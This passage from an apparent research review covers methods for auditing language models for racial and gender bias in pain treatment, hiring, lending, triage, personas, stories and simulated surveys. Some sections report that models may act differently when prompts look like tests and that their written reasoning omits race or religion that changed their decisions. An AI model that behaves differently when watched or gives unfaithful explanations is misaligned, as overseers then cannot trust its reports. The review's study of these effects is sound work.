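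In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their responses. An audit with such cases would find no bias because the model makes no judgement. For the main tests, the researchers instead described the patient's behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a limb. They either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name.

The second study, in November 2026, used 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each configuration was one model with a particular setting, such as reasoning switched on or off. Most configurations answered the same six cases and 50 more from Q-Pain, a public set that a clinician wrote to test for bias in pain treatment. The researchers collected 58,080 responses and compared those for seven groups of patients with those for White men.

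None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Before correction, only 25 had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 69 that chance would produce if every test were independent and could easily reach that level. Many could not, because a comparison with six cases can have a p-value below 0.05 only if all six differences are in the same direction.

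When the researchers corrected the results separately for each model and outcome, six differences remained significant. All six were in Q-Pain cases that stated the patient's race, and in each the model either rated a Black patient's pain higher than a White man's or offered opioids to a Black patient more often than to a White man. These effects were small. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points, too little to matter to a patient.

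The evidence on pain ratings is strong because the researchers could rule out even modest differences. On the Q-Pain cases, the equivalence bound was about a quarter of a point or less for every comparison. For opioids, some bounds were as high as 16 percentage points, both for offering the drug and for choosing the high dose, so the researchers could not rule out a serious gap. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases also offered opioids to at least 95% of White men, which left little room to offer them more often to any other group.

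The models differed far more from one another. With the same White male patients, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of its responses and the small Llama 3.2 in 93%. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 on a local computer recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points less often than a fuller copy on a commercial service. The software and prompt format also differed, so the compression may not be the cause. A hospital's choice of model and settings could therefore affect a patient's treatment much more than the patient's race or sex did in these tests.

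The first study also shows how a single name can create a false finding. When only names signalled the group, Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. When the other groups were compared with the second name, Todd Walsh, the average difference was only 0.01 points. An audit that used only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against White men.

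All of this applies to short cases with fixed-format answers. Longer medical notes or open-ended discussions of treatment might allow more bias.

### Medical audits that did find differences

Other medical studies are much less reassuring. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes demographic bias in these models as pervasive. For example, it cites a study in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients.

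*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the largest audit, a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues. Nine models judged 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social and demographic labels, producing more than 1.7 million outputs. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to the summary, they recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

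Omar and colleagues, like Young and Matthews, found shifts towards more treatment for Black patients, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The shifts in the pain audit were tiny, however. Researchers have documented doctors undertreating Black patients, but extra treatment can also do harm, since unnecessary invasive procedures carry risks.

The kind of label probably explains part of the remaining difference. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while Omar and colleagues also varied housing, income and sexuality. In a separate audit described by Young and Matthews, Jarrett and colleagues compared emergency priorities with what later happened to patients. They found that homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Some of these labels also give doctors practical information. A doctor might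 have good reason to keep a homeless patient in hospital longer, for example, but a patient's sexuality is no reason for a psychiatric assessment.

The task matters too. Young and Matthews asked models to rate pain from a description of someone's behaviour, which leaves less room for social assumptions than deciding who needs a mental health assessment, as Omar and colleagues asked models to do. The two studies would be much easier to compare if they had used the same task.

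Newer models may also have improved. Researchers who ran the Q-Pain cases on GPT-2 and GPT-3 found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender, while Young and Matthews found almost none in current models. An earlier test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases found that neither race nor sex affected pain ratings or opioid recommendations. This is better evidence of change than the hiring studies provide, because the first two studies used the same cases, though their prompts and statistical methods differed.

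Some reported bias may be noise. In another of their studies, Young and Matthews found that changing a patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors of up to 23.7% in medical decisions, so noise could explain the lower rates, and ruling it out would require a noise floor for the same model and task. The 43.8% rate would be much harder to attribute to noise.

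At least one conflict between studies remains unexplained. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication than men. Young and Matthews tested several Qwen models and found no difference between men and women that remained significant after statistical correction. The two studies used different versions of Qwen and different clinical tasks, and neither shows which of these explains the conflicting results.

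## How the form of a test changes its verdict

Studies of hiring and medicine often disagree about the same models, but they usually differ in their cases, wording and questions all at once. To isolate the effect of the question, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models the same 600 requests for money in several formats. The requests were for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote them by hand, modelling them on appeals from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, and varied the claimant's name to signal race and sex.

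When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places lower than White ones on average. Hispanic claimants also ranked slightly lower, though not significantly, and Black claimants ranked about the same as White ones. An auditor could therefore report that the models favour minorities or that they penalise Asian people, depending on whether the audit used only ratings or only rankings.

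These differences are all small. A gap of 0.067 places amounts to losing one place in every 15 rankings. The cause of the hardship mattered far more. When the models divided $10,000 among several claimants, people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had led to it.

Lukk ran this third task in two ways. In transparent comparisons, the requests were identical except for the names, and the typical model always gave everyone the same amount. In disguised comparisons, each claimant also had a different story, and Lukk rotated the names so that no group had better stories overall. Equal splits then fell to 2% of the comparisons by race, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

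Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate bias, but some of this increase could be noise. The $121 figure averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation adds to it. This variation is large in comparisons of different stories and absent from equal splits. Running the disguised comparison with names that all signal the same group would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

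### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran included a control of this kind when they tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models: Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, which have downloadable weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they took 12 invented files from *AgentFairBench* and put 40 different names on each, five for every combination of four races and two sexes. Nothing else in a file changed with the name.

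The models rated each applicant's priority from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision (to interview, approve or escalate), and ranked applicants in groups of four. The main rankings were disguised. Each contained four files of different quality, and every race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list.

The researchers chose one main test before collecting any data, so they could not pick the most striking of many comparisons afterwards. They tested whether the difference between Black and White job applicants reverses between rating and ranking, and found no reversal. The difference changed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

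The ratings still suggest a small advantage for Black applicants, of 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half the size of Lukk's. The interval for lending implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would be convincing for a single test but narrowly misses the stricter threshold for 36 tests.

The gap in hiring was only 0.2 percentage points in the yes-or-no decisions, but the 12 files may have included few borderline ones, and a clearly strong or weak file gets the same decision under any name. A yes-or-no answer can also hide a large difference in how a model rates two files. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. The average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model shortlisted both versions every time.

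### Which effects the results rule out

To interpret their null results, Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's effects, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings, as the smallest differences that would matter. Their first set of hiring rankings was too small to exclude a 0.067-place penalty, so they added 3,000 requests. The combined data rule out a difference of more than 0.052 places between Black and White job applicants.

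| Test | Smallest difference it would detect 80% of the time | Does it rule out a difference as large as Lukk's? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.064 points | Yes, narrowly |
| Rating, lending | 0.042 points | Yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.026 points | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring | 0.074 places | Yes |
| Ranking, lending | 0.132 places | No |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 places | No |

*Differences between Black and White applicants in the study by Vohra and Ravikiran.*

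The rankings in lending and triage are too imprecise to rule out a difference of 0.067 places, whatever their averages. In triage, a penalty that moved Black patients down one place in every five rankings could easily go undetected.

Even in hiring, the equivalence bound does not cover the group that Lukk found to be penalised. It applies to Black applicants, and Vohra and Ravikiran give no comparable bound for Asian ones. Lukk's benchmark showed a penalty of 0.067 places for Asian claimants and no ranking penalty for Black claimants.

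The test with planted disparities has a similar limit. When the researchers added a disparity of 0.25 places to the triage rankings, their method measured it as 0.19, with an interval well above zero. When they added one of 0.05 places, the method measured it as 0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which includes zero. The method therefore detects large gaps reliably, but not gaps of the size in dispute.

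Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's aid requests on their five models. Black claimants again did better in ratings and Asian claimants worse in rankings, but both intervals included zero. The reversal might be specific to aid requests or depend on Lukk's ranking format, which did not allow ties. It could also be partly due to chance.

### Why ties say nothing about preference

Vohra and Ravikiran ran three other kinds of ranking besides the disguised ones. They also showed each model its own request in a new session and asked what the request was for.

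| What the four applications contained | Rankings in which all four tied | Requests that models described as a bias test |
|---|---|---|
| The same file under names of four races | 100% | 89% |
| The same file with different hobbies or neighbourhoods, names from one group | 100% | 89% |
| Four different files under names of four races | 0% | 2% |
| Four different files, names from one group | 0% | 5% |

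*The last column covers answers that models gave in their own words.*

When applications are identical and the instructions permit equal ranks, a tie is the correct answer. A model with no racial preference would give it, but so would a model that lets race influence its choice between two applicants with different strengths. The ties therefore cannot distinguish a fair model from a biased one.

The simplest explanation for both the ties over hobbies and Lukk's equal splits is that models treat applications alike when only irrelevant details differ. Lukk suggests instead that models may have recognised the transparent comparisons as tests of race or gender bias, because they rarely split the money equally when the requests differed in the cause of the hardship. But that cause, unlike a hobby, is a plausible reason to give more or less.

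Models may still recognise the tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for every transparent comparison by race, but also for 70% of the disguised comparisons and 74% of those in which all the names came from one group. The list itself therefore seems to have prompted the answer. The models' answers in their own words are better evidence that disguise works, but they cannot show that recognition caused the ties, because the requests that models recognised were also the ones with identical applications.

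Other experiments show that signs of a test can change a model's answers. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a sentence that called the prompt part of a model evaluation greatly reduced bias, though that bias came from the models' own values rather than from a demographic cue. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models which pronoun fitted a person with a certain physical feature, such as long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or resembled a test question, the models favoured "they" more and "he" less. They may have learned from their training text that such questions usually come with careful answers, without detecting that they were being tested.

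### Forced choices and the order of candidates

Banning ties creates a different problem, because a model with no reason to prefer either candidate must still choose one. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared pairs of résumés that differed only in a section on community work and interests, which could signal an ethnic background. When ties were allowed, seven of nine open models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs. When ties were banned, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and candidates from other groups were chosen 0.39 times as often as the Anglo candidates they were paired with, a ratio that would look like severe discrimination in a real hiring process.

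Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious because it disappeared when they allowed ties. But a tie can conceal a weak preference, so this does not prove there was none. In their individual scores, which are better evidence, any effect of ethnic background shared across the minority groups was below 0.13 points out of 100. This suggests that a forced choice can make a trivial difference look alarming.

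Order also mattered in Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, where the first applicant on the list gained 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine rankings. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between the two effects is not significant, so the study shows only that order can matter about as much as demographics.

The direction of the order effect varies. Roy and colleagues found that four open models favoured the résumé that came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Auditors can prevent order from distorting a comparison between groups by showing every group equally often in each position. When an employer lists applicants alphabetically, the order effect can favour some groups over others because surnames differ between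 groups.

The format does not always change the verdict. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models on anonymised résumés that signalled ethnicity and sex through subtle cultural details. The models ranked Chinese and Caucasian candidates above Indian and Malay ones, whether they scored résumés for a shortlist or compared them directly. When scoring, they also ranked men above women in all four ethnic groups, but in direct comparisons they ranked Indian and Malay women above men of the same ethnicity.

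### How much answers change on their own

Bellibatlu and colleagues show why an auditor should measure a separate noise floor for each decision. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work through 16 invented patient cases in stages, from triage to prescribing and paperwork, and ran each case ten times unchanged. Across all decisions, 8.7% of pairs of identical runs disagreed. The rate was 2.2% for whether to move a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for whether to be cautious about a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria.

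A flip rate of 10% would therefore be far above the noise floor for intensive care and well below it for controlled drugs. Comparing it with the overall floor of 8.7% would be misleading in both cases.

In a small pilot, they changed the patient's description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and 6 of 24 answers changed. That might look like a demographic effect, but 5 of 24 also changed when they sent the original description again. (Some of the prompts also differed in wording by mistake, so neither figure is reliable.)

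Turning off a model's randomness lowers the floor, but not always to zero. It eliminated disagreement in three of four models on the researchers' own computer, while gpt-oss-20b, running on a commercial service, still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers reduced Claude Haiku's floor by 39%.

An audit with randomness turned off may also give the wrong result for a product that leaves it on. If a cue raises the chance of "yes" from 49% to 51%, a model without randomness always switches from "no" to "yes", which greatly exaggerates the effect. If the cue raises the chance from 60% to 90%, the model answers "yes" both times and the audit misses the effect. Vohra and Ravikiran turned randomness off wherever they could, so their yes-or-no test could have missed effects like this.

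### Do a model's stated reasons reveal bias?

A simpler approach would be to look for mentions of race or sex in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried this with real résumés and prompts that told the models not to discriminate. In a simple version of the test, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black and White candidates at almost the same rate. When the prompt included the company's name, location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, the same models recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White ones. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

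None of the models' explanations mentioned race or gender, even where the gap was significant. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such hidden influences in hiring, lending and university admissions. One language model suggested details that might matter, and the system added or removed each detail and compared the tested model's decisions. A detail counted as a hidden influence if the difference was significant after correction for multiple testing and the tested model cited the detail in no more than 30% of the responses where its decision changed.

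Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across seven models, the hidden effects of gender all favoured women and those of race all favoured minority groups, by about 1.5 to 6 points.

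A language model rewrote the applications and could have changed more than the intended detail, so some of these effects may have other causes. The researchers removed 42% of the proposed details after a quality check but acknowledge that some flawed ones may have passed.

Mentioning a group does not prove that it influenced the decision either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but in loan decisions it sometimes described demographics as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The system counted such remarks as citing the detail, so Grok could appear to have fewer hidden biases because it discussed demographics more. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found only a limited link between reasoning and results, with a correlation below 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias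 in the answers across five models. An auditor can use stated reasons to decide what to test, but still has to change the cue and see whether the decision changes.

### What a sound audit needs

The most useful audit tests a model in the setting where people will use it, with the same wording, answer format and randomness. If an employer plans to use a model to rank applicants, testing how it rates each one separately is not enough. Some differences between the test and actual use don't affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran found no group gap whether models wrote their decisions as text or submitted them through a software function.

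Auditors also need to check that every group appears with equally strong applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring prompt, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White ones under one new wording, but the schedule had given Black names weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was only −0.01 points.

A sound audit uses several names for each group, as Young and Matthews recommend after their pain study, and preferably more than one type of cue. It should include a comparison in which the group does not change, to show how often the method finds a gap by chance. It should also include a planted disparity, no larger than the smallest gap that would matter, to show whether the method can detect it.

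Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running each version of a case several times, in random order, and reporting the noise floor for every decision under both versions. To find out which group benefits, the auditor also needs a test of direction such as McNemar's. With 25 changed answers, at least 18 of the changes must be in the same direction for the result to be significant. If the cue has no effect, collecting 25 changed answers would take between 140 and 1,125 different cases, depending on the decision. Vohra and Ravikiran had 12 files per field, and Bellibatlu and colleagues had 16 cases.

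## How models portray groups and social concepts, compared with data from people

Researchers check how a model portrays groups by comparing its output with human-validated data, meaning texts, ratings or labels that people produced or checked. Audits of advice or hiring do not need such data because they compare a model's answers with one another. That method can miss errors in portrayals, because a model could describe every group in equally warm terms and still get all of them wrong. The Ring study had no human-validated data to compare with the phrases its models used about minority neighbourhoods.

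### Three ways to misrepresent a group

Suppose researchers ask members of a group to rate their trust in their neighbours from 0 to 10, then have a model answer as members of the same group. If the people average 6 and the model averages 4.5, the model makes the group look 1.5 points less trusting than it is.

A model's average answer can also match people's average while its answers vary too little. If five people answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the model answers 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, both sets average 6. But two of the five people answer below 5, and the model never does. The standard deviation is 2.8 for the people and 0.6 for the model.

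Finally, a model can get the relations between variables wrong. Suppose half the group is poor, 40% of the group distrust their neighbours, and the two are unrelated, so 20% are both poor and distrustful. A model could reproduce the 50% and the 40% exactly but make 36% of its simulated members both. Then 72% of its poor members would distrust their neighbours, compared with only 8% of the others, when the true figure is 40% for each.

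Too little variety within groups also makes group membership look more important than it is. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a test of simulated survey answers, uses a measure called eta-squared:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Suppose two equally large groups average 4 and 6 on some question, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. The variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 4, so group membership accounts for 20% of the total. If a model reproduces both averages but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.5, the variance within groups falls to 0.25 and membership accounts for 80% of the total (1/1.25). A researcher who trusted the model would conclude that people's opinions depend mostly on their group.

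### What human data can check

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that how a model should be checked against human data depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A study that estimates a population's average needs a model with accurate averages. A study of how opinions are distributed also needs the right mix of answers, and a study that predicts particular people needs a model that gets each person's answers right. A model with accurate averages may still fail the other two checks. On the paper's three human datasets, the models' answers varied less than people's and did not reliably predict individuals.

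The type of human data matters too:

| Human data | What a match supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | The model portrays people much as they portray themselves | Whether other people would portray them any better |
| Population statistics | Groups appear in stories as often as in life | Whether human writers do the same |
| Ratings of groups | The model reflects what the raters said | Whether the raters were candid or correct |
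| Survey answers | The model reproduces opinions on those questions | Other questions, and how opinions would change |
| Judgements of realism | The text seems plausible to readers | Whether real exchanges follow the same patterns |

### Personas and self-descriptions

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write personas, which are fictional profiles that stand in for real people, for example when a company designs a product. They asked 126 people in the United States six open questions about their character, values and daily life, and collected 756 self-descriptions. They then had three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5) answer the same questions in the role of each participant, with prompts such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman". Four versions of the prompt gave increasing detail, from race alone to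 a full profile with occupation and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas, one for each combination of participant, model and prompt version.

In every racial group, the participants' most typical words were ordinary ones such as "people", "work" and "life". The models' typical words included "resilience" and "Atlanta" for Black personas, "ancestors" and "wisdom" for Native American personas, "heritage" and "abuela" (grandmother) for Hispanic personas, and "hiking" and "Midwest" for White personas. Racial and cultural vocabulary remained prominent even when the prompt contained a full profile.

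The models' tone was also more positive than the participants'. On a scale from −1 to 1, a sentiment-scoring program gave Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48. A filter for hostile language would not detect such flattering stereotypes.

The clearest sign of flattening is in how much the descriptions varied within each group:

| Group | Models' personas | People's self-descriptions |
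|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| Native American | 1.10 | 1.91 |

*Average difference in meaning between descriptions of the same group, when the prompt gave only race.*

Participants varied about equally within each of the five groups. The models wrote fairly varied White personas but much more uniform Asian and Native American ones. Some loss of variety was inevitable because a model received the same description for every member of a group, while each participant could draw on their own life. But this was also true for White personas, so it cannot explain the differences between groups.

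The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. The paper defines variety as one minus the similarity between two descriptions, averaged over pairs. For groups of this size, that average cannot exceed about 1.05, so the published figures must be on some other scale. The paper also reports high "novelty" for personas of minority groups, but it calculates novelty as the gap between a group's variety and that of the whole collection. A group whose personas are unusually alike therefore scores as novel, so this result mostly repeats the one in the table.

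Another problem is that the prompts gave the models a race, while none of the six questions to participants mentioned one. A person told to write as an Asian American might also mention heritage. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) made a fairer comparison by using portrayals that people and models wrote from the same prompts. The portrayals by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still contained more racial stereotypes than those by people, so the difference in instructions probably does not explain the whole effect.

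### Who gets which part in a story

A model's story can assign roles to groups that the user never mentioned. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 for *Laissez-Faire Harms*, a peer-reviewed study that appeared as an extended abstract in 2025. They collected the stories between August and November 2023, so all five models are now old.

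The prompts described everyday scenes at school, at work and in relationships, without stating a race or sex. Each of the 50 scenes had two versions, such as one in which an American student excels in a subject and another in which an American star student helps a struggling one. Shieh and colleagues inferred race from the characters' first names, as they explain in the fuller version of the study, released in 2024. They used the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race, and split each name between races in the same proportions as the voters who had it. If 80% of the voters with a name were Hispanic, each character with that name counted as 0.8 of a Hispanic character.

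Relative to their share of the US population, minority characters were underrepresented in stories about one successful person and overrepresented as the struggling student, the patient or the defendant. Across 15 school subjects, with 1,000 stories for each, Claude named the struggling student Juan 1,380 times (about 9% of the stories) and the star student Juan once.

Chance cannot explain such a difference, but the ratio of 1,380 to 1 depends on a single story. Models also tend to reuse a few names, which can turn a moderate association into an extreme ratio. Shieh and colleagues compared the stories with population figures, so they cannot say whether human authors would have cast the parts more fairly.

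Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same stories for characters from outside the United States and found them in 9,710. They report that characters of minority nationalities were over fifty times more likely to have the weaker role than the stronger one. The prompts probably caused much of this. In a request for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", the stronger character has to be American, so a foreign character will usually be the weaker one.

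The researchers tried to address this by having GPT-4.1 Nano write 292,500 more stories in which the strong character came from one of 195 countries. They conclude that a US-centred bias persisted, but only 172 of these stories contained a character from a country other than the one in the prompt, which is very little evidence about who gets the weaker role.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*. They collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded what the model chose for 18 others. They measured each association by its lift:

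lift = share of characters with trait b among those with trait a / share with trait b among all characters

The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that had a lift of at least 2 and were significant after a multiplicity correction, and 247 people in the United Kingdom rated whether these reinforced harmful stereotypes. By these ratings, each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and 12 gave Jewish characters jobs in finance unusually often. More capable models did no better, although such models score almost perfectly on a standard multiple-choice test of bias.

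Lift is calculated only from a model's own outputs, so a high value can reflect a true association, such as the one between being retired and being old. Lift also doesn't show how common a trait is, since a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a lift of 2. Le Jeune and colleagues reasonably relied on raters to judge harm, but British raters may have missed or misjudged stereotypes that are specific to Hindi or Arabic. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so a test in English alone would miss many of them.

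### How models and people rate 50 groups

*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups that combine several characteristics. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, lower than people did, and privileged groups, such as White heterosexual men, higher.

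To measure the mismatch, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move one set of ratings to turn it into the other. For ratings in whole points, it is

distance = Σ |share of people's ratings at or below k − share of the model's ratings at or below k|, summed over every point k on the scale

If half the people rate a group 2 and half rate it 4, while the model always answers 3, the distance between the two sets of ratings is 1, because every rating has to move by one point. Comparing averages would miss this difference, since both averages are 3. But the distance would also be 1 if the model reproduced the disagreement and rated everything one point too low. The distance alone does not distinguish bias from lost variety, so the direction in which the ratings differ also matters.

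The average distance between people and models was about 0.5 to 0.6 points, or 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of 0.32, which is how much people's ratings differed from one trait to another. A better baseline would come from splitting the raters at random and comparing the two halves on the same trait, because that would show how much of the distance comes from having a limited number of raters.

Khan and colleagues also introduce a Fidelity Parity Ratio, a measure of whether a model represents different subgroups about equally well. They treat a value below four-fifths as a warning, as US regulators do with hiring rates. If a model's distance from people were 0.45 for one subgroup and 0.60 for another, the ratio would be 0.45 divided by 0.60, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths. All five models fell below the threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. But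 a ratio can exaggerate small differences. Distances of 0.05 and 0.10 would give only 0.5, even though the model would match both subgroups very closely.

There is no true rating of how warm or competent a group is, so these results don't show that the models' ratings are less accurate than people's. People may also hide negative opinions of marginalised groups in a survey, which would make the models look harsher by comparison. Either way, the mismatch is a serious problem for researchers who want to use models to study what people say about groups.

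### One typical answer where people have many

In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) compared what people and Gemini 2.5 Flash associate with 25 sensitive concepts, such as gender, addiction and suicide. The human answers came from a public dataset in which participants gave the first three words that came to mind when they saw a word. Gemini did the same task 20 times for each concept. A program then converted every answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings were close together.

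For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model's answers were closer to a given person's than two people's answers were to each other. A model that always gave the most typical answer would do just as well, because its answers would lack the variation that separates people's answers from one another. If people's answers scatter around a centre at an average squared distance of σ², the average squared distance between two randomly chosen people's answers is 2σ², while the average from an answer at the exact centre to a person's answer is only σ².

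Durstewitz tested for this by comparing how much the distances between pairs of answers varied. The standard deviation averaged 0.042 for pairs of people and 0.012 for pairs of the model's own answers, a ratio of about 3.4, and it was lower for the model on every concept. But running one model 20 times without a persona is rather like asking one person 20 times, and one person's answers should vary less than those of many people. Giving the model a different persona each time would show how much of the variety can be recovered.

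Suicide was the only subject on which the model's answers differed more from people's answers than people's answers differed from each other. This might be because developers train models to be careful with the subject, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

### Bullying in invented conversations

Researchers also use models to generate data that would be difficult or unethical to collect, such as bullying conversations between teenagers. The law and research ethics limit access to real conversations of this kind.

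*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared human conversations about cyberbullying with ones written by language models. In the ten human chats, teenagers played a victim, bullies and supporters of each side. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 each wrote 40 chats based on the same four situations.

The models reproduced the broad structure. Each role wrote roughly the right share of the messages, and bullies issued more commands and accusations than victims did. The models were much less accurate about how people behaved within their roles:

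| | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages by victims' supporters that defend or apologise | 25% | 71% | 99% | 81% |
| Messages by victims' supporters that use humour | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Messages by bullies that use humour | 13% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Realism, rated from 1 to 5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The victim's friends argued, joked and sometimes attacked the bullies in the teenagers' chats, but mostly defended the victim in the models' versions. GPT-4o's chats were less hostile than the teenagers', and Grok-2's were more hostile. Hostility in the teenagers' chats was high at the start, rose again around the middle and then declined. The correlation with this pattern over time was −0.33 for Grok-2, 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for Llama.

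Three researchers rated the realism of short extracts without knowing who had written them. They found Llama's chats as realistic as the teenagers', so a plausible text can still have the wrong social pattern. A program trained on such chats to detect bullying might learn that a victim's friends never joke, and wrongly classify friends' jokes as bullying.

Ten role-played chats are a weak standard, however, particularly for timing, and teenagers who play a bully may behave differently from real bullies. Some of the reported differences in types of bullying may also come from the labelling, because human experts labelled the types in the teenagers' chats and GPT-4o labelled them in the models' chats. A GPT model labelled defensive messages and humour in both sets, so those differences do not have this problem.

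### Can models stand in for survey respondents?

The idea of replacing respondents goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2022), which proposed using GPT-3 to produce "silicon samples", or simulated answers from people with specified characteristics. Researchers could use them to explore a hypothesis before paying for a real survey. The proposal depends on "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that a model reproduces the different patterns of attitudes found in many groups and combinations of groups.

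Khan and colleagues also mention an ethical benefit, because simulated respondents can replace people in studies that might distress or harm them. Researchers could also try many designs on a model and test only the most promising with people, so that an error in the simulation wastes some effort but does not become a published finding.

One criticism of simulated survey answers is that they are inaccurate. In *Synthetic social data* (2025), Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo had six models answer 15 questions about hardship, the economy and democracy as people from Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compared the answers with the World Values Survey, a large international study. The difference between the models' average answer and people's was statistically significant in 94.4% of comparisons. With a survey this large, even small differences can be significant, so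 this figure alone doesn't show how far the models' answers were from people's.

Their second comparison is more useful. They drew small random samples from the human data and checked how often a sample's average was closer than the model's to the average of all respondents. One person did better than the models 47.5% of the time, two people 60.8%, and 128 people 97.6%. Two people should be very easy to beat, because their average has a standard error of about 1.8 points on a ten-point question where opinions have a standard deviation of 2.5.

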